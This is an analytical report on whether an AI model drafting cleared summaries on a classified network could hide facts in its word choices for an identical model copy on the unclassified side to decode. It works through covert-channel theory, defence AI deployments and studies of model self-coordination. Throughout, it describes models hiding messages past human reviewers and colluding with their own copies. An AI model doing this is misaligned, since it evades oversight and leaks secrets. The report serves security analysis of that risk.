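# The same AI model on both sides of a classification boundary as a ready-made decoder

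## Classification boundaries and covert channels

Governments keep classified information on computer networks cut off from the internet and from their everyday office systems, but they still have to share some of what they learn there outside those networks. Suppose an analyst on a classified network asks a language model to read reports about a port and draft a one-page unclassified summary for a shipping agency. A reviewer finds nothing secret in the summary and clears it for release. An official at the agency then pastes it into the AI assistant on her unclassified network and asks for the main points. Governments now run commercial language models on both kinds of network, sometimes from the same model family, so her assistant may be a copy of the model that drafted the summary.

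This imaginary scene becomes a security problem if the first model used its choice of words to put extra information into the page, such as which ship the analysts were watching. A spy who hides a message in an innocent letter normally needs an accomplice outside who received the code in advance. Nobody outside this network received a code, so the question is whether a second copy of the model could read the message anyway, simply because it is the same model.

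### What a release check looks for

In the United States, officials classify information by the harm they would expect if it got out. According to The IT Law Wiki, information is Confidential if they expect "damage" to national security, Secret if they expect "serious damage" and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". The level attaches to the information, so an unclassified page can properly be released from a Top Secret file if it omits anything whose release would cause damage. Agencies have to release a good deal of information from classified files because they warn companies about hackers, brief allies and local police who hold lower clearances or none, and answer to legislatures. In such a transfer, the more classified network is the high side, and the network that receives the text is the low side.

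Data crosses the boundary through equipment called cross-domain solutions. A presidential memorandum of January 2022, quoted by the legal site Lawfare, described them as tools for transferring data between classified and unclassified systems. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. Under its replacement, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for cross-domain capabilities, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026). The NSA also becomes the principal adviser on these capabilities to the owners and operators of national security systems, according to the National Law Review.

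A guard, the automated part of such a system, typically checks that a file has a permitted format and the right classification label, and that it contains no malicious code, leftover metadata, or words from a list of forbidden terms. The human reviewer has the harder job of judging whether any statement, alone or in combination with others, gives away a classified fact or its source. Both checks concern what an ordinary reader could learn from the page. A reviewer has little reason to care which of two equally accurate and harmless phrasings the model picked, so the model could hide a message in those choices.

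### The program that must not leak

This problem long predates language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on his own confidential data. The customer can block the program from files he has not chosen to share, but it must still read the data he wants processed, and it might pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that the customer would generally see no sign of such a leak, whereas a program that did its job badly would at least produce wrong outputs.

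In Lampson's examples, the program might save the data in a file for the owner to collect later, which he called a storage channel. It might encode the data in the bill, which the owner has to receive, and he called this a legitimate channel. Or it might vary its load on the machine so that another program running at the same time could read a message from the slowdowns. He called this a covert channel, a term he kept for paths "not intended for information transfer at all".

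The unclassified summary resembles the bill because it is meant to be released, and the agency that requested it must receive a copy. Under Lampson's categories, a message hidden in its wording therefore travels through a legitimate channel. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) uses the US Department of Defense's later, broader definition of a covert channel, which covers any communication channel that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. That definition includes the wording of the summary, and this report uses "covert channel" in the broader sense from here on.

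Lampson's remedy is hard to apply to prose. He proposed that the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, a principle he called masking. This is feasible for a bill, because the vendor can publish its specifications and the customer can calculate the sum himself. But an analyst who determined every word of a summary would have written it himself, without needing the model. Lampson thought that a suitably rigid bill format, far more constrained than a page of free prose, could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), though eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

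### Bits per second and bits per page

In 1983 the Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), known as the Orange Book, which included a guideline on how fast a secure computer could leak information. It classed covert channels faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth. Many terminals of the day ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as it normally printed. Channels slower than 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, since closing them could slow the machine down. Designers were to give administrators the means to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, and Gligor summarized the policy for slower channels as "don't care".

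Gligor also conceded that no specific policy lay behind the figures of 0.1 and 1, and he gave two cases to show that the right limit depends on the secret. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would release at most 18 pictures an hour from an archive of 10,000 satellite images. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the archive, and a leak that ran for so long would very likely show up in an audit. A 64-bit encryption key, however, would leak in under eleven minutes even at 0.1 bits per second, and it may stay in use for an eight-hour session. Gligor thought 0.002 bits per second a more suitable limit for such a system. An audit would not reveal what had leaked, because a sender can encrypt the data before leaking it.

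The Orange Book's rate thresholds suit released documents even less well. A channel inside a running computer has a rate because the sender can use it repeatedly, whereas a summary is released once and its readers can study it for as long as they like. Suppose one page is released each day with three hidden bits, enough to identify one ship among eight. The channel averages about 0.00003 bits per second, nearly 3,000 times below the Orange Book's lowest threshold, but the reader learns which ship it is on the first day.

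Two researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory gave this objection a mathematical form. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, started from the standard measure of a channel, its capacity, which is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably in the long run. They then described a noise-free channel on which the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on, doubling each time. After *n* bits the sender has used

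1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

units of time, so the average rate is *n* / (2ⁿ − 1), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The capacity of the channel is therefore zero. Yet a four-bit message gets through perfectly in 15 units of time. An even blunter case of theirs is a channel that delivers 100 bits in its first instant and nothing but noise ever after; its capacity is zero too.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed the small message criterion as a measure to use alongside capacity for short, sensitive messages. It sets a tolerance for how many bits may leak, in how much time, and with what fidelity. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that fail only under a fast, continuous one. The port summary is plainly vulnerable to a small, fixed leak, and for documents like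 it the useful figures are bits per page and the number of pages.

### The prisoners' shared secret

None of these measures determines who could read the message. In Lampson's examples, the reader is the program's owner, who presumably knows what to look for. In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories drew attention to the reader with a story about two prisoners in separate cells who need to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages, partly because he hopes to slip in a forgery, but only if he can read every one. The prisoners accept, so they must coordinate through messages that look innocent to him.

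Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces the problem to schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which a host lets a message through only if it can decrypt it and confirm that it contains the agreed content and nothing else. Simmons showed that if the same content can be sent in several equally valid forms, the sender's choice among them can carry information even though the host recovers exactly the text it expected. He called this a subliminal channel. In the digital-signature systems he examined, it could carry as much information as the open message.

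Before any message passes, the sender in Simmons's scheme secretly gives the receiver a number that the inspectors do not have, and the receiver uses it to recover the concealed text. Simmons argued that for everyone else, detecting the channel is as computationally hard as breaking the signature scheme. Any hidden message needs a convention, which is a mapping from hidden values to signals that sender and reader both use. In Simmons's scheme, the secret number supplies that convention. An accomplice is a person or system on the low side that received the convention in advance. A decoder is whatever recovers the hidden value from the released text.

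This requirement gives a security officer something to look for, because the parties must have exchanged the convention at some point. The drafting model and a low-side copy of it need no such exchange, because whatever they have in common came from their developer. Whether that can replace the prisoners' secret depends on what copies of a model share.

### What two copies of a model share

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Models differ mainly in their weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the program predicts text well. Two deployments with identical weights run the same model, wherever the machines are. Engineers cannot read weights as they read ordinary program code, so they cannot inspect a model and certify that it will never leak. In this respect, a model resembles most application software, which Gligor considered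 untrusted even on highly secure systems.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions, conversation and memory. Thousands of instances can run on one set of weights at once, and one instance ordinarily has no access to another's conversations. The high-side drafter and the low-side assistant are two instances. The assistant is a fresh copy if it has the drafter's weights but none of its instructions, history or memory.

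The context is all the text an instance receives as input: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, any pasted documents, and the conversation so far. Weights normally stay fixed while people use a model, but the context changes with every message, and a different context can produce very different output from the same weights. The drafter's context includes the intelligence reports. The assistant's context includes the released page and whatever the shipping agency has added, but not the reports, so the assistant could not use any convention that depended on their wording.

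Sampling turns a model's calculations into words. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token it could use. After "the vessel left the", it might give "port" 60 per cent, "harbour" 30 per cent and other tokens the remaining 10 per cent. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and a random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used. These and similar settings make up the sampling setup. Two instances with the same weights and the same context can therefore write different sentences, so a low-side copy that reads "harbour" has to allow that the word may have been drawn by chance.

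## Which models run on both sides, and how alike they are

Google, OpenAI and SpaceX each provide AI models for the US Defense Department's unclassified work and have agreed to supply its classified networks too. Nobody has said publicly whether any of them installs the same model on both sides.

### How the Pentagon grades cloud services

The department, which has called itself the Department of War since an executive order in 2025, grades cloud services by how sensitive their information is and how much harm a failure would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the requirements for each grade, or Impact Level. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) lists four of them:

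- Level 2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but still needs safeguards.
- Level 5 covers controlled information that needs additional protection, along with unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

DISA merged Level 1 into Level 2 and Level 3 into Level 4, according to Rice's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2018). Rice describes Level 5 services as running on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and Level 6 services as running on SIPRNet, its network for Secret information.

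Pentagon announcements also mention a Level 7, which is not on DISA's list. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes it as supporting highly restricted data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) refers customers who need cloud services above Secret to the intelligence community. Level 7 therefore probably means Top Secret work, but no official definition appears to be public.

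A Level 6 cloud must stand alone or connect to Secret networks, and Rice listed physical separation from unclassified systems among its requirements. A vendor therefore can't serve both sides from one set of machines. It has to install a separate copy of its model inside the classified environment, and somebody has to bring in every later update. DISA authorises a particular service rather than the company that sells it, so approval at Level 5 does not carry over to Level 6. A vendor could still install identical weights on both sides, but the two could easily end up on different versions because one may get an update months before the other.

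### GenAI.mil

The Department of War opened GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified AI work, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. It said at the launch that all the platform's tools were certified for Level 5. On 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil, also at Level 5, and Grok for Government, from a supplier it calls Starshield AI. Grok is the model family of xAI, now part of SpaceX. The department reported the same day that 1.7 million of its more than 3 million personnel had used the platform.

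All three products seem to differ from what the public uses, though it's unclear by how much. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls the product a "custom version of ChatGPT". Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* refers to the Department of War's own version of Gemini. In *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, the department described the technology covered by its agreement with xAI only as based on the Grok family of models. A custom version might have retrained weights, or it might equally have the commercial weights with different instructions and features, running in a government data centre.

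Getting a model onto the platform takes time. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a ChatGPT for controlled information began in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected it in early July. It arrived at the end of August. Military Times reports that a former defence official told Defense One the preparation includes security testing involving DISA and the NSA. Developers may release new commercial models in the meantime, so even the unclassified government version could lag behind the public one.

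### The classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements to deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. It named seven companies in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), so some reports count seven and others eight. The department's official text, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It does not list any models. Google will presumably supply Gemini and SpaceX Grok, but the department has not confirmed either.

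OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), first published in February, describes a cloud-only deployment in classified environments. OpenAI keeps control of the safety systems around the model, including classifiers (programs that check whether a use crosses agreed limits), and says it will not provide models without safety training. It also claims that other AI laboratories have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work. If that is true, some models on classified networks behave differently from their public counterparts, either because a developer retrained them or because it removed filters outside the weights. OpenAI made this claim while defending its own contract and gave no details of any competitor's model.

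These statements show that the companies agreed to deploy their models, but not that anyone uses them daily. The evidence for actual use is a Defense One report, which Edwards (2026) cites in *Cameron Stanley* for the claim that GenAI.mil already hosts products from OpenAI, SpaceX, Google and others at Levels 6 and 7. But the department's own releases put the GenAI.mil products at Level 5, and Military Times describes the platform as separate from the department's classified AI work. The report may have confused GenAI.mil with the May agreements.

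GenAI.mil may eventually run on both sides of the boundary. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, said at a conference in the summer of 2026 that "we're looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels", as Edwards reports. This was an intention, and Edwards gives no date for it. In November the department renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, but its existing programmes continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The department does not appear to have announced any move above Level 5 since Stanley spoke. If it extends the platform, staff on both sides might choose from the same products, and matching models would become more likely.

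The main change since September concerns Anthropic, whose Claude models the department had planned to offer on GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted contractual limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the department refused. It then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A California judge sided with Anthropic in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. A spokesperson has since told MeriTalk that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

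### What is not public

The department and its suppliers have not disclosed whether any model runs with identical weights on both sides, which versions run where, or what government-specific training those versions received. OpenAI's promise not to supply models without safety training rules out one kind of difference, but OpenAI could keep it by supplying either the ordinary commercial weights or a specially trained variant.

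Product names aren't enough to establish whether both sides run the same model. Grok for Government has modes called Auto, Fast and Expert, which could be separate models or one model that spends more or less time reasoning. A vendor can also replace a model's weights without changing its name. Someone with access to both installations could check fairly easily by comparing cryptographic checksums of the weight files. A checksum is a short value computed from the files that will almost certainly differ if even one number in them differs. Matching checksums would show that the files are the same, but the two systems could still have different instructions or sampling setups.

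### Degrees of sameness

The actual pairing is unknown, so later claims about "the same model" need to be clear about how the models are the same. The examples below are illustrations, and the department has confirmed a pairing only for the custom assistants.

| How the two models are related | What they share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | The whole trained model | A vendor installs one release of its model on both networks |
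| Identical weights, different instructions | The trained model, but not its context | Two custom assistants built on one version of ChatGPT Mil, for travel forms and for planning |
| Older and newer version | A developer, much of the training text and perhaps some ancestry | The classified network keeps last year's Gemini after the unclassified one has moved on |
| Commercial model and fine-tuned government variant | The weights from which the variant started | A vendor trains its public model further so that it answers more military questions |
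| Two models of one family | A developer and many of its training methods | A large Gemini model drafts a summary and a small, fast one reads it |
| Two vendors' models | Some of the same public text | Gemini drafts a summary and ChatGPT reads it |

Two copies of the same model can still differ slightly. Engineers often round a model's weights to fewer digits, a step called quantisation, so that it fits on cheaper or smaller hardware. If the classified data centre has fewer chips than the commercial one, a vendor might install a rounded copy there, whose weights would not be strictly identical to the original's. Its answers would usually resemble the original's, but its probabilities would shift slightly, and two words that were almost equally likely could swap ranks.

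Models on opposite sides of the boundary normally have different instructions. Edwards puts the number of custom AI agents on GenAI.mil at more than 100,000, and many of them may share weights but follow different instructions. In the port example, the inputs differ too, because only the drafter can see the intelligence reports.

How alike an older and a newer version are depends on how the developer made the newer one. The developer may continue training the old weights, so that the new model inherits a great deal, or start again from random weights and keep only the name and much of the training text. The public rarely learns which. Stanley said that the department's process for authorising software can take up to two years and can leave an AI model outdated before anyone uses it, so a gap between versions is quite plausible on government networks.

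A government variant may be closer to the commercial model than next year's commercial release will be. Fine-tuning a model means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves in some chosen respect. A vendor might do this to reduce refusals when officers ask about weapons, or to teach the model military formats. The model keeps most of what it learned earlier, but fine-tuning can also change unrelated habits of wording. The table's order is therefore only a rough guide to likeness, since a heavily retrained variant could be less like its parent than a lightly updated successor is.

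Developers often train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one in the same family, which is called distillation. The small model picks up some of the larger one's preferences despite having fewer weights. Models from different vendors usually have no such direct link, but they were trained on many of the same public web pages, which now include a good deal of text that other models wrote.

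GenAI.mil already lets users choose which model to use. One defence official told Nextgov that he liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work, and that the department wanted people to be able to choose. Two colleagues who receive the same cleared summary might therefore give it to different vendors' models. The department says it uses several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Whether that variety would also hinder covert decoding is a separate question.

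### The public internet as a low side

The most widely available low-side models are outside government. Anyone with an internet connection can use a commercial version of ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, including a foreign intelligence service with an ordinary-looking account. If the high-side drafter had hidden something in a published page, the intelligence service could question a public model about that page as often as it liked, with different questions each time. The Pentagon would not see those conversations. The vendor might, but a request to analyse a government web page would look like ordinary use.

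A public chat assistant is not necessarily a fresh copy, even if its weights match the drafter's. Vendors add standing instructions, and some assistants store memories of earlier conversations. Many developers sell direct access to their models through an API, which lets a customer leave out much of this material and sometimes adjust the temperature. Some publish the weights of certain models, so anyone can run an exact copy on their own machines, where the vendor cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. The department has not said whether any of its eight classified-network suppliers will provide a model with published weights.

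An assistant can read a web page without anyone pasting it in. The Department of War describes Gemini for Government as grounded in Google Search, which means it can look up web pages and use them in its answers. If an employee asked a low-side assistant an unrelated question about the same port, a summary on a public website could enter the assistant's context. The answer would probably mention only the summary's open content. Still, the page can reach the assistant without an accomplice, and the employee need not know that it came from a classified network.

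Some unclassified pages never reach the internet. The port summary might count as controlled unclassified information, in which case the shipping agency could share it with authorised readers but not publish it. DISA tells the department's cloud customers to make sure developers don't move controlled information into Level 2 environments or their own corporate networks. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays isolated in the government environment and that it doesn't use the data to train its public or commercial models. If both hold, the public ChatGPT should not receive a controlled summary or learn from the government's conversations about it.

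Removing a model from government networks does not protect text that has already been published. OpenAI refers to an earlier Anthropic agreement for classified deployments. If Claude drafted any text under that agreement that reviewers then cleared for the public, the department's later ban did not stop the commercial version of Claude from reading it. The public version may have changed since, and Anthropic may have retired the one that matched the drafter, but the text remains available to later models.

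## What a low-side copy needs in order to decode

A published summary can sit within reach of a copy of the model that drafted it for years without anything leaking. For a hidden message in the port summary to get out with no accomplice, five things have to be true at once:

1. The signal survives release.
2. The released text reaches a low-side copy of the model.
3. The copy holds the same convention as the drafter.
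4. The copy looks for a message.
5. What the copy recovers reaches a person or changes an action.

A human accomplice knows the code, knows to look for a message and wants to use what he finds. Identical weights could at best replace the code. Whether a copy would look for a message, and who would see what it decoded, depends at least as much on how people use the model as on its weights.

### Getting the text to a matching copy

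The officer who reviews the port summary may cut a sentence or replace a word without suspecting anything, which could easily destroy a signal that depends on exact wording. A signal that depends on which harmless facts the page includes would survive these edits as long as the page still contains the same facts.

The copy must then receive enough of the page. Many assistants search a collection of documents and pass the model only the passages that match the user's question. A model that receives one paragraph can't decode a signal spread over the whole page. If an employee pastes in a colleague's notes on the summary, the model receives the colleague's words instead of the summary's.

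The low-side copy must also be the right version, and the low side may have switched to another one by the time someone reads the page.

These requirements are not hard to meet. If an office releases a lot of text to people who use AI assistants every day, some of it will probably reach a matching copy intact eventually.

### One set of weights, two behaviours

It is tempting to assume that a model must be able to read its own code. But the drafter and the reader do different jobs: one summarises the intelligence reports, and the other picks out the main points of that summary. Write *f* for the drafter's way of turning values into signals, and *g* for the assistant's way of turning signals back into values. The message always gets through only if

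*g*(*f*(*v*)) = *v* for every value *v*,

which means that *g* must be the inverse of *f*. Both behaviours come from the same weights, but under different prompts, and nothing guarantees that one undoes the other. People have the same trouble. Someone who would hide a spare key under the third flowerpot might start with the doormat when looking for a key in a stranger's garden.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this mismatch. In its game, one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light, and a partner who sees only the light guesses the animal. Both players also have safer options with lower payoffs. As the first player, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw. As the partner, it guessed "cat" when the light was on and "dog" when it was off. The model had a convention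 for reading the light but didn't follow it when sending, so two copies that played this way would do no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro used the same convention in both roles and could coordinate with itself.

Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 had previously taken the safe option, paying to show its partner the animal, in about 75 per cent of games. After it was told about the copy, it did so in only about 5 per cent and instead relied on the light, which it switched on for either animal. Hayler and colleagues conclude that models act as if they had a consistent idea of the natural convention when they have none.

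Models show a similar gap in ordinary language use. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared how well 14 models produced a suitable answer or word, as speakers, with how well they judged one, as listeners. Many models judged better than they produced, and judging an item correctly did not reliably predict producing a correct response to it. This evidence bears on codes only indirectly, because a code doesn't have to be correct, and the message still gets through if both sides make the same odd choice.

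There is also reason to expect copies to match. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model reads and writes with the same parameters, which makes the two processes far more symmetrical than psychologists usually assume they are in people. A copy could in principle also work backwards, by estimating for each ship how likely it would have been to write this page. Its estimates would be less accurate because it would have to guess which reports and instructions the drafter had. Identical weights therefore make a shared convention more likely than it would be between unrelated models, but how much more likely has to be measured for each model and prompt.

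### What the page reveals and what the copy recovers

A page may contain a message that no available reader can extract. Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi (2010), in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, provide a way to keep the content of the page apart from the success of the reader. They start from a measure called vulnerability, which they credit to Smith. It is the probability that an ideal reader, who knows how likely each secret is and how each secret affects the output, names the secret correctly in one guess. For a secret *A* and an output *O*, it is

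V(*A* | *O*) = Σₒ p(*o*) · maxₐ p(*a* | *o*).

For each output, the ideal reader picks the likeliest secret, and the formula averages her success over all the outputs.

Smith preferred this to the usual measure, the average number of bits leaked, because the average can mislead. In his example, as Hamadou and colleagues present it, two programs handle a secret 16-bit number. The first prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints only a 1. The second always prints the last three bits. The first leaks fewer bits on average, about 2.2 against 3, but someone who reads its output can name the number about one time in eight, compared with one time in 8,192 for the second. If the secret is an encryption key, the first program is more dangerous.

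Real readers may have mistaken beliefs, so the paper defines belief-vulnerability as how often a reader is right when she picks the secret she believes is most likely. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 0 to 3. Without a tip, she is right 25 per cent of the time. An accurate tip about whether the number is odd or even raises this to 50 per cent. If the tip is always wrong and she trusts it, she is never right, which is worse than guessing blindly.

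In the port example, the ideal reader's score depends on the drafter and the page, while the copy's score also depends on its own assumptions about the code. A simple model shows how much the two scores can differ. Suppose the drafter wants to convey which of *K* equally likely ships the analysts are watching, using one of *K* signals. One way of pairing ships with signals is the obvious choice, or focal mapping. The drafter and the copy each independently adopt this mapping with probability *p*, and otherwise draw a one-to-one mapping at random.

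Both sides adopt the focal mapping with probability *p*², and then the copy is always right. Otherwise at least one of them is using a random mapping, and the copy is right one time in *K*. Its expected accuracy is therefore

*p*² + (1 − *p*²)/*K*.

With four ships, the copy compares with two better-placed readers as follows.

| Probability *p* | Accomplice who has the drafter's mapping | Reader who always uses the focal mapping | Copy that uses the focal mapping with probability *p* |
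|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 62.5% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 92.5% | 86% |

The middle reader scores *p* + (1 − *p*)/*K*, which is the page's vulnerability to an ideal reader who knows how the drafter chooses but not which mapping it drew this time. The copy does worse because its choice varies too. Its score depends on *p* squared, so a weak tendency towards the focal mapping helps very little. At *p* = 0.3, the copy is right 32 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for a blind guess.

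Longer messages are even more fragile if both sides choose a new mapping for each part. When a message has ten parts and *p* is 0.9, it arrives intact only about 21 per cent of the time, compared with a little over 81 per cent if each side chooses one mapping for the whole message.

The assumption that the two sides choose independently could be wrong in either direction. Copies may share quirks that lead both to the same unusual mapping, which would raise the accuracy. But their different prompts may make different mappings look obvious, and the low-side copy's accuracy could then fall below chance.

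### Why a copy would look for a message

The official at the shipping agency asked her assistant for the main points. That request gives the assistant no reason to look for a hidden message, even if it could decode one. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) found that isolated copies of some models can read each other's signals, but they told both copies about the game and asked the receiving copy to find the answer. They leave the case of a receiving copy without such instructions to future work.

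A copy might look for hidden messages without being prompted if training had left a tendency to do so in its weights. A developer could create this tendency by accident, or someone could create it by tampering with the training. The drafter would share it, since its weights are the same. However, a model could easily have a tendency to hide messages when handling secrets without having a tendency to search public pages for them, or vice versa.

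The drafter might instead be hiding messages because of an order in its context, which an insider could have added to its standing instructions or an outsider could have planted in a document it reads. The low-side copy doesn't receive the instructions and normally doesn't receive the document, so it has no more reason to look for a message than before. Whoever wrote the order knows there is a message. If he also specified the code, he is an accomplice who can read the page himself. The copy is useful to him only if he let the drafter choose the code, because then he doesn't know how to read the message.

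Released text could also affect a low-side model if a developer later trained it on that text, but this would not be decoding. Decoding recovers a particular fact, such as a ship's name, while the model reads with its weights unchanged, whereas training changes the weights and may leave a general tendency. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model trained only on number sequences from a teacher told to love cats sometimes came to love cats too, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Nief and colleagues found that, in small open models, the effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of a small add-on (a LoRA adapter). It also mostly faded when the model's standing instructions differed from those used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers under its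 training instructions, but in 1 per cent under another set.

Whether a model shows a tendency in its weights can therefore depend heavily on the context. A low-side copy might share the drafter's tendency but never show it, because its instructions differ from those on the classified network.

A copy might look only at pages that seemed to be its own work, but the evidence that models can recognise their own writing is mixed. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models had written a text scored close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some models did clearly better than chance at recognising their own text, while another study found that models chose whichever answer they thought best.

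Models react to their own text even when nobody asks them about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion weights and grew with size. It also weakened when the model wrote as one character and read as another, roughly as a drafter and an assistant with different instructions would. This result shows only that a copy has some internal trace of who wrote the page, not that it searches the page for a message.

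### Four ways a page might meet a copy

How much the copy has to do for itself varies a great deal with who is using it.

| What happens to the page | Does a copy read it? | Why would the copy look? | Where would the result go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in an archive | Only if someone opens it there with an AI tool | No reason while it lies unread | Nowhere |
| An analyst pastes it into an assistant | Yes, probably once | Only because of a disposition in its weights | Onto her screen, if the assistant mentions it |
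| An agent ingests every release | Yes, along with all the others | A disposition, or a task that involves finding patterns | Into files, messages or decisions |
| A foreign service queries the public model | Yes, as often as the service likes | The service asks it to | To the service |

The archive is harmless for now, but releasing a page is hard to undo. Someone may load the whole archive into an AI system ten years later, when the ship's movements no longer matter but a source's name still might.

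The analyst who pastes the page into her assistant wants only a summary. If the assistant named a ship that the page doesn't mention, she would probably assume the assistant had made it up, as language models sometimes do. She might also report it, which an accomplice wouldn't do. If the assistant recovered the name but left it out of its answer, no person would learn it, and an assistant without memory would lose it when the conversation ended. A strict security officer could still object, because the Defense Department's definition of a covert channel doesn't require a person to read the message.

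An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision, is more worrying because it can act on a message without telling anyone. An agent that schedules port inspections might move one ship up the list, and the people who see the schedule wouldn't know why. It also reads many pages and may keep notes, so it can compare the pages. But recovering a ship's name doesn't tell the agent what to do about the ship. It would also have to share the drafter's purpose or receive that purpose in the message. A shared purpose is a good deal more to expect from identical weights than a shared code.

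The foreign service case requires the fewest assumptions, because the service's officers already want the secret and can tell the public model to look for it. The copy needs no disposition of its own to look and only has to supply the convention. The service can also ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. If the copy favours the focal mapping and is otherwise random, this raises accuracy at *p* = 0.5 from 44 per cent towards 62.5 per cent, the figures in the last and second-to-last columns of the accuracy table.

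The service cannot tell which pages contain a message, since nobody has arranged anything with it. A model told to find a hidden meaning may well produce one whether or not it exists. Suppose 10 pages out of 10,000 carry a message, and the model reports finding a message in 9 of those 10 and in 5 per cent of the others. The service then has about 509 reports, of which 9 are genuine, and even those may name the wrong ship.

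Later events could help the service tell which readings are right. If the navy boards a ship that the model had named a month earlier, the service has a reason to trust that reading. After enough such cases, it could work out the code and no longer need the copy.

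## Focal points, and how often copies of one model choose alike

Whether a low-side copy can read the drafter's message depends heavily on *p*, the chance that each side adopts the obvious mapping. Nobody appears to have measured *p* for released documents. But economists have studied how people who can't talk to each other choose the same thing for more than sixty years, and in 2026 two groups of researchers ran similar tests on language models.

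### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Any time and place would work as long as both people chose the same one, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that people can often coordinate like this if each knows that the other is trying to, because some option stands out. That option is called a focal point, or Schelling point. Which option stands out depends on who is choosing, so two tourists might do better to wait at the Statue of Liberty.

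Schelling's puzzle is a matching game in which two players who cannot communicate win by choosing the same option. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Each of the 100 ways to match is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing their choice alone, so standard game theory gives no reason to prefer one. People nevertheless often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

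In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described how conventions guide people who face the same problem repeatedly. A convention is a regularity, such as driving on the left, that people follow because they expect others to, although a different one would have served them just as well. Precedent sustains it, since whatever worked last time stands out next time. In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Sugden traces many of the theory's key ideas to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). A fresh copy of a model has no precedent to follow, so whatever it shares with the drafter must be in the weights or in the text it reads.

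Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran matching games in the laboratory and distinguished several ways players might succeed. A player who has to name a flower may say "rose" because it is the first that comes to her mind, or because she expects it to be the first that comes to her partner's. She may also look for a rule that would lead them both to the same flower if both applied it.

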